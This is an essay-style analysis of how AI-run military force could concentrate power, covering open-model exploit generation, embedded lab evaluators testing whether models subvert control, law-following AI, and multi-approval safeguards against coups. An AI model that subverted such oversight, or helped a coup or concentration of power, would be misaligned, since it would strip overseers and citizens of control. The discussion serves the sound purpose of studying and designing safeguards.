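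These models are only months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

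A gap of three or four months may not matter much for some kinds of attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. A stronger private model could no doubt do this faster, but an attacker only needs to attack before the update arrives.

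Attackers already use such models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine hacking software with cheap open models or with access they buy from illicit resellers. The agency says the attacks exploit only familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. The attacks are easy to detect now, though the agency warns that this could change.

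On this evidence, open models have enabled many more people to steal data but haven't created any new armed elites. Stealing data from a badly protected company is very different from holding a province, and a downloaded model doesn't come with drones, factories or electricity. The evidence is more worrying for a coalition whose own force consists of machines, because a hacker who takes over its drones gets an army without building one. Finnveden and colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. They think some hacks might cause worldwide problems if power were highly centralised, but not if it were more decentralised.

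Newcomers can also break a bargain by using up the gains from peace. A and B together collect 40 a year more in peace than in war. If outside groups could each extort 5 a year, eight of them would take the whole gain, and with a ninth, A and B could no longer both do better by keeping the peace. This assumes that the winner of a war could get rid of the extortionists. If the winner would still have to pay them just as much, the extortion would make A and B poorer without giving them any new reason to fight.

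A and B could respond by agreeing that only they and their allies may train or run powerful AI, and by having the enforcer look for anyone else who does. This rule would protect them from new rivals, and the exclusive right to use powerful AI would be very valuable, so the rule would both create rents and reduce violence, as the theory says limits on access do. It would work better for future models than for existing ones, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

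### A few holders or one?

A lasting bargain among a few holders of AI-controlled forces is most likely if their forces are similar in strength, a war would badly damage all of them, and they agree on terms before any holder gets far ahead. They would also need an enforcer that none of them could secretly control. Rule by one becomes more likely if one holder pulls ahead quickly or in secret and can win without destroying much of what it wants to capture.

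The public figures on AI models give some support to the first outcome. The best free models are about three months behind the best commercial ones, so a lead in software looks hard to keep. METR's findings count against that outcome, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could extend its lead with models that nobody outside the company has seen. Neither source measures armed force. A holder with slightly worse software but ten times as many drones might still win, so the number of independent arms factories may matter more than the number of good models.

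We know least about whether AI could enforce the bargain. Nobody has yet built an AI system that two armed rivals trust to punish either of them. Without one, a few elites who control AI forces could still keep the peace as long as each could hurt the others, but any of them could reopen the bargain after getting better AI. And if small groups could cheaply acquire forces strong enough to threaten them, neither a single ruler nor a coalition of three could expect to last.

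## Would an open access order stay open if citizens' work and military service were not needed?

The bargains described so far keep most people out. In an open access order, any citizen can start a company, a party or a church, and the courts treat it like any other. Politicians there would still like to grant monopolies, and business owners would like to hold them, so North and colleagues have to explain what stops them from closing access again.

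### How competition keeps access open

Every privilege harms somebody, and in an open access order the people it harms can organise against it. Suppose a government gives one company the only licence to run buses in a city. A natural state could refuse the other bus owners permission to form an association, but an open access order can't. The owners may not need a new association, since North and colleagues think any existing group can oppose the licence, whether it began as a business, a party or a congregation. The opposition party also has a reason to join in, because it wants votes.

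Innovation makes privileges harder to keep. A company that invents something earns a rent until its competitors catch up, and by then somebody else has often invented something better. A government that relied on railway owners may find that haulage firms have grown rich without its help and owe it nothing. The government can't keep money from its opponents because it can't decide who gets rich.

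Political and economic competition therefore depend on each other. An opposition party has few places to raise money without independent businesses, and a successful business can buy a law against its competitors when there is no opposition party. This is another form of the double balance, which in a natural state requires economic privileges to match armed strength. In an open access order, it requires an open economy to accompany open politics.

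North and colleagues suggest that a country can be an open access order if only a third of its population has full rights. If so, it could take away the rights of more than half its people and remain one.

This explanation requires only that citizens can organise and cause trouble for a government that ignores them, not that they are useful to it as workers or soldiers. AI should make organising easier, since a few people with AI agents can run a campaign or a company that once needed a large staff. It should also speed up innovation, and so make rents change hands faster.

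Citizens may find it harder to put pressure on governments, though. They do this with votes, money and strikes, and a strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' work. A few AI companies could also become gatekeepers. If every new firm or party depends on their systems, these companies can refuse to serve a particular one, much as a natural state can refuse to grant an organization a charter.

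### Can an open access order fall?

None of the regressions that North and colleagues list in their 2007 paper began from open access. Germany in 1913 comes closest, but they classify it as a mature natural state on the doorstep, and they treat the 1920s as part of its slide towards the Nazi order. This is convenient for the theory, because the Weimar Republic of the 1920s looks quite like an open access order on paper. All adults could vote, people could found parties, and businesses could incorporate without special permission.

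North and colleagues reasonably warn that a country can adopt elections and company law without becoming open, because the same institutions work differently where access is limited. But if we conclude from a country's collapse that it was never open, no collapse can count against the theory.

Recent events provide a better test. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from V-Dem, which collects ratings from thousands of country experts, and finds that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The 44 countries held 41 percent of the world's population, and 74 percent of people worldwide lived in autocracies. In 30 of the 44, governments were increasing repression of civil society, which includes the independent organisations that the theory relies on.

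Many of these cases fit the theory, which predicts that natural states will slip back. But the list also includes Italy, Britain and the United States. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for how well the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in one year, to the lowest level in over a century, while its election scores stayed about the same.

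V-Dem measures democracy, and a country's score can fall while people remain free to start companies and parties. The theory predicts that American businesses, associations and opposition politicians will push back, and it is too early to know whether they will succeed. The decline is also a problem for the rival theory, because it happened while governments still depended on their citizens for work and taxes.

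### Votes in return for soldiers

In the rival view, citizens gained rights because rulers needed them. The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue this in a book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017), describing the modern democratic republic as a product of wars that required both manpower and money.

NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* summarises their history, which runs from Athens to the present. Medieval armies relied on heavy cavalry and had little use for peasants, so aristocrats kept their power. Gunpowder weapons required large infantries, and elites had to concede some rights to recruit enough soldiers. In the Second World War, the American military actively recruited black soldiers only when it ran very short of men, and after the war black voters became a more valued bloc. Ferejohn worries that professional armies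 and robots now "make ordinary people less important to defending the homeland".

Technology seems to determine how many soldiers a government wants. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, so a million men would soon have starved. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. They shrank after about 1970, as cruise missiles and other precise weapons made large numbers of men less useful.

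The railway result is more reliable than the cruise missile result, because governments mostly didn't build extra track in expectation of war. Cruise missiles may have appealed to governments that wanted smaller armies anyway, and Onorato and colleagues can't rule that out.

They also found no general jump in army size after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army. The timing is therefore a problem for the rival view, because most American states had given the vote to all white men by the 1830s, before railways made armies of millions possible. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a LessWrong post about robot soldiers, raises the opposite problem, that pikemen, longbowmen and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500 without bringing democracy.

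Another commenter suggests that skill matters more than numbers, and that ordinary people gain power when the best fighters, like the heavy infantry of Athens, come from a class too large to bribe individually and organised enough to make demands. If so, ordinary people's future power would depend on whether wars are won by thousands of young engineers flying drones or by a few executives with the best AI.

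*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of the link between military service and votes. It covers 1,371 country-years, from the early nineteenth century to the late twentieth, in which some men still couldn't vote. In 47 of these, a government extended the vote to more men. The table shows the estimated chance of an extension in a given year.

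| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

At these rates, the chance of at least one extension during a four-year war is about 40 percent with conscription and about 6 percent without it.

Ingesson and colleagues considered two reasons why conscription might have this effect. A government may offer the vote in exchange for service, which would predict reforms mainly during wars and mainly for men. Or it may fear the armed men it has trained, which would predict broader democratic reforms, especially once the soldiers are home and free to revolt. The data fit the exchange explanation better, because conscription had no clear effect on votes for women alone and didn't make a transition to democracy more likely, even just after a war.

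Conscription hasn't reliably protected democracies from coups. French conscripts helped to defeat a revolt by officers against Charles de Gaulle, but Chilean conscripts took part in the coup of 1973. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore remove a safeguard that has often failed.

The estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 47 extensions. More importantly, they concern how men gained the vote, and people may keep a right after the reason for granting it has gone. Mass armies were already becoming less useful when a wave of democratisation began in Portugal in 1974, and V-Dem's population-weighted measure of democracy kept rising until 2003. If smaller armies undermine democracy, they do so slowly, or only where governments can also manage without their citizens' work.

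An essay in Project Syndicate describes a precedent for a group losing power after losing its military role. European aristocrats justified their privileges by fighting, and their claim to rule weakened once they gave up war for life at court. But their power faded very slowly, and the British House of Lords could still veto most laws until 1911, centuries after knights had stopped deciding battles.

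### Votes in return for work and taxes

A government that no longer needed soldiers would still need revenue, most of which now comes from people who work. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers what happens as workers' share of national income falls towards zero. In a milder version, people stay rich through shares or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

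Rising pay wouldn't rule out either version. In a simple model in the paper, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which gives employers even more reason to buy machines.

How much tax could a government still collect from work? Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most it could raise, as a share of national income:

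(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive half of all income, the government can raise at most 40 percent of national income by taxing them. The maximum falls to about 9.5 percent if workers receive a tenth of all income, and to about 1 percent if they receive a hundredth.

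Irwin and colleagues propose replacing the lost revenue with a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that an AI model processes. Only final consumers would pay it, not businesses that use AI to make something else. A government that relied on this tax would need citizens with money to spend, which might give them some influence. But if most of them lived on government benefits, the tax would only return money that the government had paid out.

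Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, expect governments and companies to lose interest in ordinary people once AI does their work. They compare this with the "resource curse", in which a ruler who lives off oil has little financial reason to build schools or listen to taxpayers. A government that lived off a few AI companies would be in the same position. They suggest watching where governments get their money. A steep rise in the share of revenue that comes from taxes on companies would be a warning sign. In 2022, that share was 11.5 percent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5 percent in the United States.

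In *War by Other Means* (2026), the political scientist John Severini argues that a state whose force comes from private firms will come to serve those firms, as states once had to serve the people who fought for them. Companies can withdraw their contribution by cancelling a contract, much as citizens could by deserting or dodging the draft.

Google refused the government in 2018, when its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. North and colleagues could cite this as an example of open access, since nobody punished Google for refusing. But the data company Palantir took over, and the programme grew from a $70 million contract to a $1.5 billion one. Where anyone can enter a market, the government can usually find another supplier, so a single company's refusal does less to constrain it.

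### Where the comparison with oil states fails

Some oil states do provide for their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

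Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend according to the threats they face. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he began to expand public services. Oman is therefore a less reassuring example than it looks, because a ruler whose machines could defeat any rebellion wouldn't have the same reason to be generous.

It also matters whether a country was democratic before it gained resource wealth. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource wealth and stayed democratic throughout. They suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain places, or only since the oil price rises of the 1970s. Norway, too, was a democracy long before it found oil. Perhaps a country that already has strong parties and courts can stay democratic after gaining a source of wealth that would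 entrench a dictator elsewhere. If so, today's rich democracies are better placed than the comparison implies, though Norwegians still worked and paid taxes after the oil arrived.

AI also differs from oil in that competitors can make more of it. A ruler who controls an oil field can keep its rent for decades, whereas an AI company has to keep improving its models or lose its customers, and free models are only a few months behind the best commercial ones. Competition may therefore pass much of the gain to whoever uses AI, though it wouldn't restore anybody's job.

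In other ways, the comparison with oil states understates the danger. Oil states still need people to guard the wells and police the capital. Many are also trying to develop other industries before demand for oil falls, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens. Drago and Laine see no equivalent pressure to prepare for the end of AI.

Pensioners are a harder case for their argument. Retired people in rich democracies mostly do no paid work and no military service, yet governments spend enormous sums on them, largely because they vote. Parties compete for votes whether or not the voter is productive. Workers also support pensioners, because they have parents and expect to grow old. No democracy has yet had to function with almost everyone in the pensioners' position, and one could do so only if governments that lost elections still handed over power.

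### Could machines hold a hostile country?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that losers accept election results because a movement large enough to have a chance in a civil war also has a chance of winning an election, so it may as well campaign. This reasoning holds as long as the side with more people wins wars. If a party with 40 percent of the votes controlled most of the drones, it could ignore the result, and the majority could resist only by making the country ungovernable.

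The post suggests that robots may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that governments may soon be able to find and kill dissenters cheaply. One commenter replies that the hard part of ruling a territory is getting people to accept the government. If they don't, they turn to strikes and sabotage, and a modern economy then produces very little for its ruler. He estimates that governments lose such struggles 5 to 20 percent of the time, which would be a serious risk for a ruler who has other options.

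His opponent answers that a ruler may not want a modern economy full of people, and that popular consent matters much less if robots can guard the mines and factories used to make more robots. The first commenter doubts that any number of robots could protect a mine from a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel almost everyone nearby. A third participant says the disagreement depends mainly on whether a ruler would be willing to do that.

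For example, suppose a country yields 100 a year, and a hostile population would stop working and sabotage half of what the machines produce. The ruler can satisfy the population by giving up 30 a year. The table shows what he keeps, ignoring the cost of using force.

| Ruler's choice | People produce 80, machines 20 | People produce 20, machines 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Make concessions | 70 | 70 |
| Hold down a hostile population | 10 | 40 |
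| Kill or expel the population | 20 | 80 |

As long as people produce most of the wealth, even a ruler with no scruples does best by making concessions to them. Once machines produce most of it, he would gain by getting rid of the population, and only his own reluctance or fear of outside intervention would protect people.

Mass killing would become unprofitable again if people settled for 15 a year, because the ruler would keep 85, more than he could get any other way. Better surveillance would help people less. If his machines found saboteurs well enough to limit the damage to a tenth, he would keep 72 by holding the population down. That is less than the 80 he would get by killing or expelling it, but slightly more than the 70 he would keep after giving up 30, so even a ruler unwilling to commit mass killing could refuse concessions.

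Rulers will always need consent only if people remain economically valuable, or if rulers won't kill on a vast scale and machines can't pick out rebels precisely. For machines to replace consent, a ruler must either be willing to kill or expel most of the population or have surveillance that makes this unnecessary. Robots must also be able to run the mines and repair themselves with very little human help, which they can't do yet.

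Another participant in the debate objects that recent wars haven't required occupation, since an attacker can destroy an enemy's air defences and factories from a distance and leave. That may be true of foreign wars, but a government facing a revolt at home has to stay in the country afterwards.

Iran's rulers showed in January 2026 that a government may kill thousands of its own citizens to stay in power. Killing or expelling most of a population goes much further, and a ruler with human forces needs many thousands of people who are willing to help. A ruler with machine forces needs only the few people who could switch the machines off. He might well prefer to pay the population 15 a year, but people who can no longer strike or rebel cannot make him keep paying.

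## Could AI-run force be placed under the doorstep conditions?

Elites in Britain, France and the United States met the doorstep conditions while they could still hurt anyone who broke the rules. English lenders, for example, could refuse to lend to the king. A ruler or company with obedient machines would have less to fear from these elites, so rules for AI-run force will probably have to be agreed before anyone has such force. The people closest to having it will want to know what they gain by agreeing.

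### Who can overrule an AI company?

Rule of law for elites would mean that courts, or some other outside body, hold everyone who owns or commands powerful AI to the same rules. The political economist Andrew Hall argued in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, January 2026) that Anthropic was a long way from this. The company had just revised its constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the model should behave and that Anthropic uses to train it. The constitution includes a rule that Claude should not help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

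Hall praises the document but says it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at will. He compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who supported religious tolerance and opposed torture but set up nothing that would make his successors do the same. Hall sees the same weakness in the documents that OpenAI and Google have written for their AI.

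His alternative draws on North and Weingast's work on England after 1688, when the king had good reason to keep his promises because parliament funded the state and could credibly threaten to remove him. Hall suggests that an AI company might also gain from accepting limits, because it would earn more trust and attract better researchers. The king accepted limits because he kept needing parliament's money. An AI company may benefit from accepting them today, but it will need its researchers' goodwill much less if AI takes over most of their work.

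As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven people who could see safety evaluations and internal deliberations, and could delay any deployment by 90 days. Employees could also trigger a delay by petition. The board's power would have to cover models a company uses only internally, because Forethought warns that models doing a company's own AI research could pose a significant coup risk.

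The enforcer needn't be a government. Hall's example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, treats the same board as a warning, because in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting it. Stanger's reading is more convincing, because the board's decisions were binding only on particular posts, and Zuckerberg kept control of the rules. An outside board at an AI company would need power over the rules themselves, including the text of Claude's constitution, so the company would have to give up much more control than Meta did.

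In a later newsletter, Free Systems reported that Anthropic now uses the "Dictatorship eval", a test from Hall's group, to train and evaluate its models. This could make Claude harder to misuse, although a good score means less once a company trains on the test. Using the test gives nobody outside Anthropic any power over the company.

### Inspectors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, roughly the access that its own employees have, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them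 to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the examiner, whereas METR has its access because Anthropic chose to give it.

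The redactions can also be extensive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment. A House of Commons committee asked about this, and White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, refused to hand over the unredacted report but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. In 1689 the Commons could imprison the officials who had failed to feed the navy, but it has much less power over an American company's research records.

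OpenAI's terms are tighter. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods people use to control them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, they can say so.

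Transluce will have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide whether to grant any further access. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a few people might have exclusive access to. Transluce takes no payment, will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

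NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

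METR has different rights at the two companies because it negotiated with each separately. At OpenAI, its first assessment covers a single large training run. North and colleagues would call these arrangements privileges, since each depends on who the evaluator is and what the company was willing to grant. No evaluator can order a company to stop anything, but evaluators make it harder for a company to hide a growing lead, which is useful because others can respond only to a lead they know about. Hall had also predicted that the first company to accept oversight would put pressure on its competitors. That pressure seems to have led Altman to promise access, but not yet to provide it.

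Governments could set the same rules for every company. So far the American government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. According to Stanger, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which companies may give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain powerful models. The National Security Agency chooses the models using a classified process, and the government showed the detailed framework to only a handful of companies, so nobody else can check whether it treats all companies alike.

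In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to regulate brokers. Models would eventually have to pass the body's tests before companies could release them in the United States. Stanger objects that the industry would again be overseeing itself, as Meta did. This is a little unfair to FINRA, because American law requires most brokers to join it and a government agency supervises it. Unlike the Oversight Board, a body like that could continue to regulate a company that no longer wanted oversight.

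### An AI that obeys an office

A lasting organisation needs its members to obey an office, whoever holds it. Under the Weimar Republic, German soldiers swore loyalty to the constitution. On the day President Hindenburg died in August 1934, they had to swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Even so, some officers who took the new oath tried to kill him ten years later. A software update could change whom an army of machines obeys just as quickly, and might leave no trace of the old loyalty.

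Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a safeguard against this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that would break the law whenever their masters told them to. A law-following AI would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse illegal orders. They think governments especially should use such systems, which should follow at least the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars had imagined programmers translating statutes into code, but current models can read laws in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law already does with corporations.

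An AI-run army that followed the law could obey an office rather than the person holding it. If a president lost an election and refused to leave, the machines would stop taking his orders when his term ended and start taking his successor's.

But somebody has to decide who won the election and, more generally, what the law is. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, but admits it isn't clear how they should interpret it when different parties make contradictory claims. They could accept the view of the government's lawyers. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. The department withdrew the memo in 2004, but an AI system that deferred to the department's lawyers would have followed the memo until then. If the AI's developer decided instead, a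 private company would have the final say on what the law means for the army.

The courts are a better choice, but they can take months to rule, and a drone may have to act within minutes. A system could try to predict how a court would rule and do nothing when the answer was unclear, but rebels could then stop the army from acting by creating enough legal confusion.

An army that strictly follows the law can still help a government seize power. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and such an army would have enforced them. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup may be perfectly legal and need separate prohibitions. Lawfare expects that governments may try to amend AI constitutions, which in the United States would raise questions about free speech. A government with the power to amend them could delete the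 rule against helping it seize more power.

European lawyers had a similar problem after they separated the king's office from the king, and solving it took a parliament that could refuse consent. For AI-run force, the equivalent would be a court or legislature that the head of government can't replace and that has to approve any change to the machines' instructions. It would have to give its approval again for every new model. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model and storing it in several safe places, so that people can check whether anyone has since tampered with the model. This check can't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

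Politicians who expect to lose office one day have much more reason to want these conditions than a ruler who expects to stay for life, because the conditions would protect them from their successors.

### Who instructs the machines?

In a dispute early in 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then banned its agencies from using Claude. The phrase "any lawful purpose" leaves the department's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, even though it sounds like a version of law-following AI.

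The ban didn't take effect everywhere. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude was still the main AI tool at US Central Command during the strikes on Iran in March 2026. The military used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, and it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. These were planning tasks, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a supplier's software directly commanded armed machines. A government would presumably find such software even harder to replace.

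*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* credits Anthropic for resisting but argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI may choose bombing targets, so that the answer doesn't depend on one chief executive's courage. The doorstep theory supports the same conclusion. A company that can veto an army's operations limits the president, but voters didn't choose it and can't remove it. In the British case, parliament controlled the navy by granting it money for specified purposes. To control AI-run force, a legislature would also have to decide what the machines must refuse to do.

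Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers in the usual chain of command, or they could need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to block them. Suppose each official has a 20 percent chance of supporting a coup and a 5 percent chance of being unable to approve a legitimate order in time.

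| Approvals needed | Chance that a coup order goes through | Chance that a legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three officials to approve gives the best protection against a coup, but it blocks one legitimate order in seven, which no army would accept in an emergency. An army might accept that failure rate for rare and dangerous orders, such as sending machines into the capital, and use the two-of-three rule for the rest. The table's figures also depend on the officials deciding independently. If the president appoints all three for their loyalty, the chance of a coup may stay close to 20 percent however many have to approve.

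Forethought also recommends that governments use AI from several independent companies to develop military systems, so that a loyalty that one company hides in its AI doesn't spread through the whole force. Outside auditors should be able to examine the models, their training data and ideally the code used to train them. Representatives of all the major parties in the legislature should learn what the most powerful systems can do and who is using them.

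Using several suppliers protects a government from a company with a secret agenda, but it also makes it easier for a government with bad intentions to find a company that will accept its terms, a drawback that the 2026 dispute makes clearer. Forethought hopes that contracts will restrain governments, since a government can't change the terms on its own. But a government can refuse to renew a contract. The restrictions would hold better if a law required every supplier to include them in its contracts.

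Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, reaches a similar view about written promises in general. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he warns that automated force could let a state do without a bargain with the rest of society. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits with no power behind them, and wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the others. He doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone could easily kill thousands of people would also be badly balanced. He would require any AI action that endangers bystanders to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. This would help a court punish an illegal order afterwards, unless the person who gave it had taken over the court.

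### Before and after someone takes the lead

Forethought argues that even powerful leaders should support these safeguards while nobody knows who will be able to seize power. Suppose three AI companies are equally likely to gain a decisive lead. Under common rules, each would earn 30 a year. Without them, the winner would earn 80 and the others nothing, so each company can expect about 27 a year and would do better by signing.

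A company that cares only about its expected income will refuse to sign if it puts its chance of winning above 37.5 percent, because 0.375 × 80 = 30. A small lead or an optimistic chief executive could be enough to raise its estimate that high. Most people are more cautious, though. If the head of a company thinks 80 a year is only one and a half times as good as 30, he will sign unless he puts his chance of winning above two in three.

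| Chance of winning | Expected income without rules | Signs if he cares only about expected income? | Signs if he is cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 40 | No | Yes |
| 90% | 72 | No | No |

A company that signs alone may fall behind, so Hall suggests conditional promises. Anthropic could offer to accept outside reviewers who can halt its work if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same. It would give up little until the others accepted, and a refusal would suggest that a company either expects to win or doubts that its competitors would keep their word. Inspectors can ease such doubts, so the evaluators now working inside the companies could make a later agreement easier, though they can't enforce one.

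Some rules may suit a company that is already ahead. White's letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems. If every company has to slow down, the leader may keep its lead and take fewer risks. The same company might be much less keen on a rule that gave outsiders control over its most powerful models.

The three companies could still reach an agreement after one had gained a 90 percent chance of winning. Together they earn 90 a year under common rules, so they could give the leader the 72 it expects without those rules and still have 9 for each of the others. The weaker companies would probably accept, since each expects only 4 a year if it refuses. But each company's share would then depend on its strength, as in any natural state, and the leader could demand more whenever it pulled further ahead.

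If the rules were already in place, the leader would have to remove them first. Forethought expects that a determined leader could remove many of them, but that other powerful people would resist losing their share in decisions and their access to information. It also thinks many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even rules that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts.
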